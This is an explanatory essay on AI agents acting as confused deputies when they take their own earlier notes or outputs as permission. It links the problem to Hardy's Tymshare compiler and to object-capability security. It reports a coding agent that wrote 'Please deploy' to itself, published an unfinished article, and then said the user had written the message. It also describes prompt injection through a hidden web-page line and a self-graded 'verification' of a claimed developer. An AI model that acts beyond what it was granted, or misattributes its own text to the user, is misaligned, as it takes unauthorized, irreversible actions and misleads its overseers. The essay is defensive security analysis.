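# Agents as confused deputies acting on their own earlier outputs

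## How an agent turns text into action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and choosing again until it has finished the task. Agents now write software, operate web browsers and deal with email for their users. The model itself only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, collects the text the model reads, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and inserts messages of its own.

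An agent therefore spends much of its time reading text that it or its harness wrote earlier. Suppose an agent tidying a code repository writes "go ahead and delete the old branches" in its working notes. When it rereads the notes an hour later, it could take that line as permission and delete the branches, even though no person has approved the deletion.

Nothing in the loop itself stops an agent from treating a line in its own notes as an instruction to delete branches. The model may recognise the line as its own note and leave the branches alone, but this depends on its training and may vary from one run to the next. A component outside the model may also refuse the deletion. Whether the deletion would succeed depends on the agent's access, which the notes cannot change.

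### One turn of the loop

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and it runs on the user's computer. Its code is public, so outsiders can see how its loop works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

The harness adds text before the request. It supplies general instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for, and a message about which folders Codex can write to and when the model should ask before running a command. It then adds any standing instructions from the user's configuration and a short notice giving the current folder. The request goes last. The context is everything the model reads on one call, including the request and all the text before it.

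The model reads the context and produces more text, including reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and contains a command to print the README. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a manual page for developers building on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

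The harness may now check the call before running it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the usual options: permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments, or a pause for human approval. If the call passes, or if there is no check, the harness runs it with whatever access it has, which could be the user's files, a stored access token, or a browser in which the user has already logged in. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) points out that a browser agent sends each request under the user's identity, and the web application receives a valid session. The login doesn't show whether the user or the agent pressed the button.

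Finally, the harness appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again. The new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the model rereads everything, including its own output. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message with no tool call. When the user replies, that closing message also goes into the next context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so near the limit the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it as the input for later turns. Such a summary can be mistaken for the user's own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines this problem.

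Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the loop into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

The action a at step t is a random draw from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of all earlier actions and their results, and the memory M that persists between sessions. The agent's own past output can enter twice, through the record of actions and through memory, which holds summaries of old conversations. No separate input specifies who is entitled to approve the action, so the model has that information only to the extent that the text happens to convey it. Siu and colleagues include it separately, in the information a checker would need to judge the action.

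### One stream, divided by role tags

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The stream contains instructions, requests, web pages and the model's own reasoning, divided only by role tags. Each tag labels the text after it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool, and signals how the model should treat that text. The assistant tag marks text as the model's own earlier output, which the model can continue from, while the tool tag marks text as outside material to use but not obey.

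Developers train models to give some tags more weight than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then users' messages. Assistant and tool messages come last, at a level named "No Authority". OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern this ranking. Under these rules, the agent's "go ahead" has no authority when it comes back under the assistant tag. The one exception is when a higher-ranking message gives authority to lower-ranking text. A user who types "carry on with your plan" has arguably done that for whatever the plan contains, though it is not obvious how far that authority extends.

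A larger difficulty is that a tag records where the harness put the text, which can differ from who wrote it. OpenAI notes that the application sets the role, that developers may submit "assistant" messages the model never produced, and that the user role also serves as "a catch-all for data". Two more sources show how this happens in practice: Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, which tells developers how to return results to Claude, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of harnesses that give text a higher rank than its origin warrants.

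| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Role tag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a diagram in the README | The user | user | Bolin |
| Notice of the current folder | The harness | user | Bolin |
| Description of writable folders and approval rules | The harness | developer | Bolin |
| Result of a weather lookup, "15 degrees" | A tool | user | Anthropic |
| Task that a main agent hands to a helper agent | The main agent | user | *When Context Gets Root* |

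The user tag is poor evidence that a person typed anything. In the weather row, though, the text's origin is still recorded, because the Claude interface has no separate tool role and developers put each tool result in its own labelled block inside the user message.

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve widely used harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found no uniform way of assigning roles. The harnesses draw on sources that few users would think of as instructions, such as directory listings and recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each change in their code). Li and colleagues describe every source by its content, its role and its scope, which can be one session, one project, or everything the user does on that machine. Scope matters for an agent's own notes because many agents keep memory files that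 the harness loads automatically into each new session. A line that an agent saves there on Monday can be part of its starting context on Tuesday, with nothing else in the conversation to show how the line arose.

Some developers try to keep the harness's own messages separate from the user's. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building agents, by default wraps fixed reminders in a tag named "system-reminder" so that the model reads them as steering notes, a convention taken from Claude Code. Reminders that a program composes during the run are not wrapped unless the developer formats them. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a cleaner method, which lets a harness add an instruction under the system role partway through a conversation. Either method gives the model a better clue about where a message came from, but the model still has to act on it.

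### Principals, provenance and prompt injection

A principal is a person or organisation entitled to give the agent permission. If a bookkeeper asks an agent to file this month's invoices, the bookkeeper is a principal and the supplier who wrote one of the invoices is not, even though the agent reads text from both. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Everything else that enters the conversation, including tool results and documents, counts as information. If an email contains instructions, the model should treat them as evidence that somebody wrote them, and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

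Under the constitution, when one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. It should treat their replies only as information, even though the same model wrote them. This seems the right way to run a team, though it stretches the word "principal". The directing agent is passing on permission that a person gave, so its instructions should carry no more authority than that person allowed.

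A program's authority is the set of effects it can cause. An agent with an unrestricted login to a company's bank account has the authority to empty the account, even if its instructions forbid it. The *Model Spec* uses "authority" differently, to mean the rank of a message, which is how seriously the model should take it. An agent may be unable to carry out the instructions in even the highest-ranked message.

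Provenance is a record of where text or a value came from. For a payment, it might show that the amount came from the user and the account number from a supplier's email. Siu and colleagues count text the agent generated among its inputs, each of which has its own provenance. They also show that the record is necessary because wording alone can't establish whether an instruction is harmful. The same instruction to delete a file may be routine housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who issued it and why.

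Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model follows as if a principal had written it. In an example from Ye and colleagues, an agent reads a web page with a hidden line telling it to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's site. The injection works if the agent sends the file. The agent with the old branches can go wrong in much the same way without an attacker, through self-injection, which means acting on a line from its own notes or its harness as if that line carried a principal's permission. Filters that look for hostile text may not help much against self-injection, since the text is not hostile and often reads like sensible planning.

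### Influence and authority

Text influences an agent when it changes what the agent tries to do. The agent's authority determines which actions will succeed if it tries them. Anything in the context can influence the agent, including the user's request, a stranger's web page, and the harness's advice to be careful, but text does not add to the agent's authority merely by being in the context.

In Codex, the limits described to the model can easily differ from the limits that are enforced. The harness gives the model a written description of the folders it may write to, and separately runs shell commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Without the description, the sandbox would still block a forbidden write. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, and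 if one has none, the description of permitted folders is only advice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) likewise classes written guidance in general as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule".

A research agent that works through a browser illustrates the parts of a harness. It can search, open pages and write notes, but its sandbox lets it reach only certain websites and one project folder. It saves its notes and resumes from them after an interruption. Suppose the agent falsely writes "the user has agreed to send the draft to the partner's site", and the sandbox does not allow that site. After a restart, the model reads the note, treats it as true, and issues a call to send the draft. The connection fails, and it keeps failing even if the model retries, rewords the request, or adds to its notes that the matter is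 urgent. The false note determined what the agent tried to do, but it did not give the agent the authority to send the draft.

The same agent can write to its project folder, however, because it needs to. If the note had been "the old source list is obsolete, overwrite it", the sandbox would have allowed the call and the list would have been lost. Gertler and colleagues describe this kind of case as a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. For this reason, they treat the permission model, the rules about which actions need a user's approval, as a separate component. In their example, the agent must get approval before it uploads a file or submits a form. How well such a rule protects users depends on where the harness looks for approval. A click that the user makes outside the conversation is hard to imitate with a note. But if the harness searches the conversation for signs of consent,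 it might accept the agent's own sentence as approval.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that security work on prompt injection has focused too much on the text. When an injected instruction makes an agent transfer money, the harm is the transfer, which the agent had the authority to make and the instruction's writer did not. On this account, filtering the text while leaving the authority alone treats a symptom, and limiting authority without asking who influenced the agent deals with only part of the cause. The argument applies to self-injection with little change. An agent with no authority would be safe but useless, so people give it authority for particular purposes. The hard cases arise when a piece of text leads the agent to use authority it properly holds for one purpose to do something else. Computer security has called this the confused deputy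 problem since 1988, when Norm Hardy described a compiler that overwrote a billing file it was authorized to write to.

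## The confused deputy under ambient authority and under object capabilities

### The compiler at Tymshare

Hardy's story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and dates the events to about eleven years earlier. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could also name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.

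Hardy and his colleagues had made the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name hardcoded in the compiler. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its home directory.

Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license, and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

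Every component had followed its rules. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the team added the license, although nobody had changed that code. To catch the problem, the team would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it isn't clear what they should have changed.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs to the compiler:

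- It could reject output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories.
- It could reject names that begin with SYSX. But the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there.
- It could reject the exact name (SYSX)BILL. The directory held other sensitive files, though, and programmers might have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

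Changing the operating system worked little better. Each new clause that let programs open some category of file created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had been working. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The team then added an operation for "switching hats", which let the compiler act under either its license or the user's rights. If it opened the debugging file under the user's rights, the request for BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two hats, and the team saw no obvious way to extend the idea to the system's other kinds of authority, beyond file access.

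Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". The user lent it authority by running it, and the license supplied the rest. The compiler needed the user's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents".

Later writers often simplify the story by giving the compiler a right to the billing file itself, as Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) does. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no need to access BILL, and its license was too broad. A narrower license covering only STAT would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics, because the compiler must be able to write to that file. Hardy warns anyone looking for another solution to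 remember that file too.

A rule that a program may never exceed its caller's authority doesn't work either, at least not in its simplest form. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes the confused deputy as a mismatch between authority and causality. A request begins with a set C₀ of privileges, each of them a pair (o, r) of an object and a right over that object. The mismatch occurs when a program, in carrying out the request, uses a privilege

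(o, r) ∉ C₀

because it happens to hold that privilege independently. Overwriting BILL fits this description, since the user had no right to write there. Unfortunately, so does writing to STAT, which the operators wanted the compiler to do on every run. One could treat the statistics as a second request, coming from the operators, but then the compiler needs some way to indicate which request each write belongs to. It is back to Hardy's problem.

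### Ambient authority and access control lists

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does, and mainstream systems still work this way. An access control list, attached to a file or other resource, records who may do what with it. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) writes the check as a few lines of code. The function receives the requester's identity, the kind of access, and the list. Itteapproves the superuser immediately. For anyone else, it searches the list in order for an entry that allows or forbids that requester the access, and refuses if it finds none. The function receives no information about why the program is requesting the file or who suggested the name.

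Authority is ambient when it applies automatically to whatever a program names, because of the program's identity. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone entitled to enter. People in that world never choose a key, so they can't show which of their entitlements they mean to use. Likewise, when a Unix program opens a file by name, the call has no parameter for a credential. It succeeds or fails according to the rights of the account the program runs under.

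Most of the time this causes no trouble. In an example from Habitat Chronicles, a user clicks "Save" in Microsoft Word, and the operating system checks that the user is allowed to write to the file. It can't check whether the user asked for this particular write. If Word tried to erase every file whose name begins with a vowel, the operating system would allow that too, because the user is allowed to erase those files.

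A coding agent with a shell tool is usually in the same position, since its commands run with the user's rights. The operating system's permission check has the same result whether a file name in a command came from the user's request, a web page, or a note the agent wrote an hour ago.

### The object-capability model

Hardy's subtitle is "or why capabilities might have been invented". Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had already published a capability design in 1966, before the incident. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a dissertation on combining programs that don't trust one another, sets out the modern version, the object-capability model.

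In this model a system consists of objects, each with code and a private store of references to other objects. A file or a running compiler can be an object. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references. A reference designates one object and also carries the right to use it, and no program can separate the two. A program also cannot make a reference out of something else, such as a string or a number. Many ordinary programming languages allow this. In C++, for example, a program can convert an integer into a pointer to any place in memory.

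The object-capability model treats data, such as numbers and text, differently from other objects because access to data depends only on knowledge. A program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is somebody's private key. Miller therefore reserves the word "capability" for references to things other than data. A program could hold the text "(SYSX)BILL", and even know what the file contains, without being able to write to the file. An agent's notes are also data, even if they sound like permission.

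Miller lists four ways in which a program can come to hold a reference:

- Initial conditions: the program holds the reference at the moment when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: a program that creates an object gets the only reference to it. If the compiler creates a temporary file, no other program can use that file until the compiler passes the reference on.
- Endowment: a program that creates another can build in references that it already holds. Tymshare's operators could have installed the compiler with a reference to STAT inside it.
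- Introduction: a program that holds references to two objects can send one of them a reference to the other. If a user's shell has references to the compiler and to one of the user's files, it can send the compiler the reference to the file.

Miller sums up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". All access comes from earlier access, and if no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing the objects do can connect the groups. An auditor can therefore trace the references to find an upper limit on what a program could affect, without predicting what the program will do. The limit may be far too high, because it includes chains that run through programs that would never pass a reference on. Miller tightens it by considering how trusted programs behave.

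Miller separates permission from authority. A program has permission to use an object if it can access the object directly. It has authority over the object if it can affect it by any means, including by asking another program that has permission. At Tymshare, the user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to destroy it through the compiler.

### The compiler with references instead of names

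Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell passes two names to `cp`, which then has to open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, `cp` needs the right to open every file that the user can open. In the second, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are all `cat` needs for this job. A file descriptor is a number that identifies an open file in a table that the operating system keeps for each running program. On a real Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, so the second command is no safer. But it shows how programs could work if the operating system stopped them from opening files by name.

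Suppose that Tymshare had built its system in this way. A normal run of the compiler would go as follows.

1. The operators install the compiler and endow it with one reference, which lets it write to STAT. They give it no reference to BILL.
2. A user asks for debugging output in a file called "debug.txt". The user's shell looks up that name among the files to which the user holds references, and finds the right one.
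3. The shell runs the compiler and passes it this reference. The compiler doesn't need the name.
4. The compiler writes its statistics through the reference from the operators, and its debugging output through the reference from the user.

Now the user types "(SYSX)BILL" instead. The shell looks for a matching reference and finds none, because the user has no access to the billing file. With nothing to pass to the compiler, the request fails before the compiler does anything. If the user gets around the shell and sends the compiler the text "(SYSX)BILL" where a reference belongs, the compiler can't write to that text or turn it into a reference. The user can't invent a reference either, because references are unforgeable. The system needs no rule against writing the debugging output to the billing file, because the user can't construct a message that asks the compiler to do it.

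The new design also handles the case that defeated the check for names beginning with SYSX. Someone who properly holds a reference to a file in that directory can pass it to the compiler, which will write to the file without any special treatment. Hardy notes that the compiler uses the same mechanism for both outputs, and that no code has to check its authority when it writes.

Some mistakes remain possible. A programmer could mix up the two references in the compiler's code and send debugging output to STAT, but this could damage only files to which the compiler holds references. An operator who has a reference to BILL could also pass it by accident, though the operator was entitled to overwrite that file anyway.

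Users of such a system need not notice much difference. When a user picks a document in an "Open File" window, today's operating systems typically give the application the document's name. Habitat Chronicles describes an alternative in which the operating system opens the document and gives the application a handle to that document only. The user clicks as before, but the click now grants access to the document as well as designating it.

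Hardy went on to build KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He had expected capabilities to take up most of the storage, but they replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that his systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists. He was less impressed by attempts to add capabilities on top of traditional mechanisms, some of which "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages". This makes sense given the `cat` example, where the two file descriptors protect nothing as long as the program can also open files by name.

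### Why the two models are not equivalent

Many textbooks present access control lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same information, a view that Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the Equivalence Myth. These textbooks start from the access matrix, a table that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971. The table has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the resource. An access control list stores one column with its resource, while a capability list stores one row with its subject. If this were the only difference, the choice between them would be a matter of convenience.

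They reply that the matrix is only a snapshot. It leaves out how the cells may change and how a subject refers to a resource. An entry in an access control list is stored with the resource and points to a subject, so a program needs some other way to refer to the resource, such as a shared system of file names. A capability is stored with the subject and points to the resource, so it both identifies the resource and authorizes access to it.

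They define seven properties, labelled A to G, on which systems differ. Properties A and D bear directly on confused deputies, while E and F matter for attenuation, revocation and delegation. They also distinguish three models that people have called "capabilities". In the "rows" model, each subject has a list of rights and can use a right without selecting it. In the "keys" model, a subject chooses a key and a door separately. The third is the object-capability model.

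| Property | Access control lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it | No, and cannot | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| D. A subject must select the authority it uses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Resources can also be subjects | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| F. A subject can pass authority only to a subject it has access to | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |

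Property D rules out ambient authority. A compiler with one key from the operators and another from the user can label each with its purpose and use it only for that. It can't do this without separate keys. But D is not enough, because a badly written program might still try every key it has until one works, which would make it a confused deputy again.

Property A deals with this case. If designating a file always conveys the authority to use it, the user can't designate BILL and leave the compiler to supply the authority. Property A also implies D, since a program that picks out a resource also picks out the authority to use it. The authority arrives in the same message as the request, which helps the receiving program keep track of what the authority is for. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs, and claim only that some models make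 good ones much easier to write.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later turned the informal argument into a proof. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when the program writes to memory. Under the capability rules, the system checks every value the program computes, and stops the program if the value is a write reference it has no right to use. Every step the capability rules allow is also possible under the access-control rules, but not vice versa.

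Their counterexample is a program that may write to location r₁ but not r₂, and that tries to store a write reference to r₂ in r₁. The access-control rules let it finish because it never writes to r₂, while the capability rules stop it because it may not hold that reference. Both sets of rules prevent the program itself from writing to r₂. The difference matters if a second program with more authority later reads r₁ and writes through the reference it finds there, much as Hardy's compiler did with a file name. Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack.

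In a 2015 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter called *Capability Myths Demolished* "a nice piece of work" but also a polemic that "cheats a bit". He complained that when critics say capabilities can't do something, the paper answers with an extension to the model and a new implementation. In reply, Frantz (2015) admitted only to "an overtone of annoyance" that the myths persist.

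Leichter has a point about the comparison as a whole. The paper compares access control lists as people have built them with the purest form of capabilities, and it describes some of the differences as true only "in practice". A designer could presumably build a better access-list system than any the paper examines. The objection seems weaker against Property A, because the argument for that property depends on the entry being stored with the resource, and a system that stored it elsewhere would no longer be using access control lists.

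### Attenuation and revocation

A plain reference gives its holder full, permanent use of an object, and the holder can pass the reference on. People often want to grant less, and object-capability systems let them do so by putting a small program between the holder and the object.

Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. Suppose a program holds a reference that allows reading, writing and deleting a file. It can create a new object that keeps this reference private and only answers read requests, then hand out a reference to that object. Whoever receives it has a read-only capability and can't extract the stronger reference, because outsiders can't access an object's private store. Habitat Chronicles adds that one can stack these intermediaries. A reference to a whole file system yields a reference to one folder, which yields a read-only reference to one file.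 At Tymshare, the operators could have given the compiler a reference that only allowed adding lines to the end of STAT. A programmer's mix-up would then have added some rubbish to the statistics without erasing them.

This technique needs Property E because the intermediary is both a program and a resource that other programs use. In the keys model, resources are doors, and doors can't hold keys, so the model can't represent such an intermediary.

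Revocation, or taking access back, looks harder because nobody can remove a reference that a program holds. Some researchers concluded that capability systems could not support revocation, but David Redell had already described a way to do it in 1974, which Miller calls the caretaker pattern. Suppose a user wants the compiler to have access to the debugging file for one afternoon.

1. The user's shell creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch.
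2. It gives the compiler a reference to the forwarder, and keeps the switch.
3. While the switch is on, the forwarder relays each of the compiler's messages to the file.
4. In the evening the shell turns the switch off, and the forwarder stops relaying.

The compiler still holds its reference but can no longer use it to access the file. If the compiler has passed the reference to other programs, they lose access at the same moment. Programmers can build in other conditions in the same way. Habitat Chronicles mentions capabilities that expire after one use and forwarders that log who received access and why.

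On revocation, the caretaker answers Leichter's complaint fairly well. Miller and Shapiro show that it needs only operations that Dennis and Van Horn's design already had in 1966. But someone has to set it up before handing out access, because a plain reference can't be revoked once it has been handed out. Nor can the caretaker erase what a program has already read. And if the object behind the forwarder replies with a direct reference to itself, the holder can bypass the forwarder. Miller's remedy is a "membrane", which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction and can revoke them all at once.

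How hard it is to revoke a capability also depends on how the system stores it. Heiser rates revocation as hard in designs where programs can copy capabilities like ordinary data and special hardware or a cryptographic signature prevents forgery. He rates it as easy where the operating system's kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a table it controls.

Some people worry less about revoking access than about where it might spread first. Under Property F, a program can pass a reference only to something it can already reach, so you can confine an untrusted program by starting it with no references to the outside. The keys model has no such limit, which may explain why many people believed that capabilities spread without control. Habitat Chronicles calls the extra reassurance of access control lists an illusion. The lists are meant to name everyone who has access, but they don't record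 when people share passwords because the system gives them no proper way to delegate.

### Three meanings of "capability" in work on agents

The word "capability" was ambiguous long before AI agents. In everyday use, a system's capabilities are the things it can do, and people who write about AI use the word this way for a model's skills. Linux has a feature called "capabilities", which splits the superuser's privileges into separate units. Heiser points out that these limit which system calls a program can make, not which objects it can affect. In Heiser's version of Hardy's story, a modern compiler overwrites a log file, and Linux capabilities do not prevent it.

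Research on agents has added to the confusion by using "capability" in at least three technical senses. The first is the sense described above, an unforgeable reference that designates an object and carries the right to use it. Agent designs often adapt this sense freely. In *AgentCap* (2026), a capability is a signed, short-lived token for a particular action, resource and session. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), it is a type of effect together with a condition on the arguments. The harness, never the model, holds this capability.

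In the second sense, a capability is a tag on a piece of data. The tag might record that an account number came from a supplier's email, or that only certain people may receive a document's contents. When the agent tries to use the value in a tool call, software outside the model checks the tag and allows or blocks the call. Holding a tagged value doesn't give the agent access to anything. Such tags are closer to provenance than to Hardy's capabilities, and a reader who expects an object capability may assume they have properties they lack.

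The third sense is the weakest. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" for a control that only decides which tools an agent can call. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call, with its specific argument values, is allowed. A harness might offer the agent a tool for issuing refunds and then accept any correctly formatted amount and destination, so that the model in effect authorizes its own refunds.

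Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three restrict access to tools by default, but none, by default, checks each call's argument values against a policy and refuses calls that fail. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, and developers can restrict its access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks to these toolkits, including a pause for human approval in LangChain.

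To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a mock-up of the merchant's system. LangChain's normal code ran the call, and the payout account changed. The tool's name was on the list, and the account number was a well-formed string. Similarly, the compiler at Tymshare had its license, and (SYSX)BILL was a valid file name.

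## When an agent takes its own text for permission

The Tymshare compiler overwrote the billing file because a user typed the file's name, but in January 2026 a coding agent published a programmer's unfinished article without anyone asking it to. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) recounts asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a local preview of the article and name its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos in it. It replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" when Dwyer asked about this.

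The agent clearly had no permission to publish, but it may not have been a confused deputy, because in Hardy's story the request came from someone other than the deputy.

### Who sent the request?

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper on how authority should pass along a chain of programs, gives a definition precise enough to test. A privilege is again a pair (o, r), here of an operation and a resource. Each principal p has a set of privileges, Priv(p). A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

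1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U). The user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D). The deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of the request.

The Tymshare compiler meets all four conditions. The user's motive doesn't matter, so someone who typed "(SYSX)BILL" by mistake would also have made the compiler a confused deputy.

In Dwyer's case, D is the agent and (o, r) is publishing to the website. U is harder to identify. Dwyer is the user in the everyday sense, but Dwyer has the right to publish to the site and didn't send the request. If U is the agent itself, it would have to both have and lack the same privilege. The earlier step of the loop, in which the model wrote "Please deploy", could count as a principal in Gallo's sense, which covers roles, service accounts and running software as well as people. But that step had the same access as the later one and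 could have published the draft itself, so it didn't lack the privilege either.

A refinement later in Gallo's paper helps. Suppose Bob may both read and write a book, and asks a program only to write to it. The privileges Bob selects, here writing alone, form the request's initial set C₀. The program carries a set Cᵢ of privileges at each step i, and the rule is

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so the set can shrink but never grow. Under the refined definition, a confused deputy applies its authority to a target named in a request, for an action outside C₀.

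Dwyer's ownership of the site no longer matters. C₀ contained the privileges the agent needed to preview the article and report on it, but not the privilege to publish. The agent's "Please deploy" could not add that privilege, because only a new request from a principal can.

Self-injection, then, makes an agent a confused deputy when:

1. No principal has authorized the action for this task: (o, r) ∉ C₀.
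2. The agent is able to carry it out: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. Text that the agent or its harness wrote enters the context and could pass for a request or an approval.
4. The agent executes (o, r) because it treats that text as a principal's permission.

If an agent invents a "yes" to something the user had already allowed and acts on it, this is self-injection, but the agent has not exceeded the authority the user gave it.

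Gallo does not discuss agents that write their own requests. The paper's example of an agent is an ordinary prompt injection, in which a document to be summarized contains instructions to delete files. Applying the definition to self-injection takes some judgement. Few users write down what C₀ contains, so it can be unclear whether a request to "tidy the repository" covers deleting old branches. It is also hard to establish causation, which the word "because" in the last condition requires, since the agent might have published the draft anyway. One could test this by deleting the suspect line from the record and rerunning the step many times to see whether the agent still acts, but the reports below don't include such a test.

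Gallo counts the compiler as the origin of housekeeping actions such as writing its statistics, so the user's C₀ does not limit them. This raises another difficulty, because one might argue that Dwyer's agent was likewise the origin of "Please deploy" and was entitled to carry out its own request. Gallo leaves open when a program may start a chain of its own, and warns that a manipulated program could misclassify an action caused by someone's request as its own. In self-injection the error is reversed, and the agent's own action is recorded as the user's.

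The comparison with housekeeping seems weak in any case. Tymshare's operators gave the compiler its license so that it would write statistics on every run. People give a coding agent access to a web server so that it can publish when they ask. An agent's housekeeping might include saving a session log, but not normally deciding that an article is finished.

### From one step of the loop to the next

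The extended definition treats a later step of the loop as a deputy and the agent's earlier text as a request the deputy receives. The definition depends on three premises, each of which can be false.

Each step of the loop is a new call to the model, and the context may not show how an earlier sentence was produced. *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a researcher, points out that many reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives. According to Anthropic documentation quoted there, recent Claude models keep that reasoning by default, while older ones drop it. A model that has lost its reasoning might see the words "please commit" in the conversation without the reasoning that led to them.

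This premise does not hold when the model writes an approval and acts on it in a single response. The O'Reilly article *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship, So I Asked It Why* gives an example. An agent sorting through a code review wrote that it would leave two problems for a later release unless the user wanted them fixed now. In the same response, it recorded both as "deferred to v1.5.8". The model still produced the record after the question and in light of it, so much of the argument still applies. But there was no new message for the harness to label, and the user had no chance to answer.

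Earlier output also arrives as an unauthenticated request, meaning one whose sender has not been established. The harness can authenticate typed input because it receives the keystrokes, but the model receives only text and role tags, and it can't establish the sender by questioning the text. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) shows a model trying to authenticate someone from inside a conversation. A user claims to be the model's developer, and the model replies that it can't check. The user then asks it to devise a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, marks the answers, and returns "Verified". Qwen and Mistral models produced detailed questions about their own architecture and training, but the conversation contained no new evidence of the user's identity.

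In that experiment a person prompts the model to deceive itself, so it is not a case of self-injection. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* distinguishes false authentication from a gain in authorization, because a model can be wrong about who the user is and still be right about what that user may access. It also warns application developers not to grant access to tools based on a model's free-form verdict. The same applies to an agent that writes "the user has agreed", because that sentence can do harm only if software acts on it.

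The remaining premise is that the harness runs the resulting call with its full access. A tool call does not usually record which line of the context led the model to make it, so the harness cannot tell a deployment that Dwyer requested from one that the agent requested. Whether this premise holds depends on the configuration, and Dwyer had been running agents with permission checks switched off for months. If the harness had asked him before publishing, the agent would have been just as confused about who wrote the message, but the article would have stayed unpublished until he agreed.

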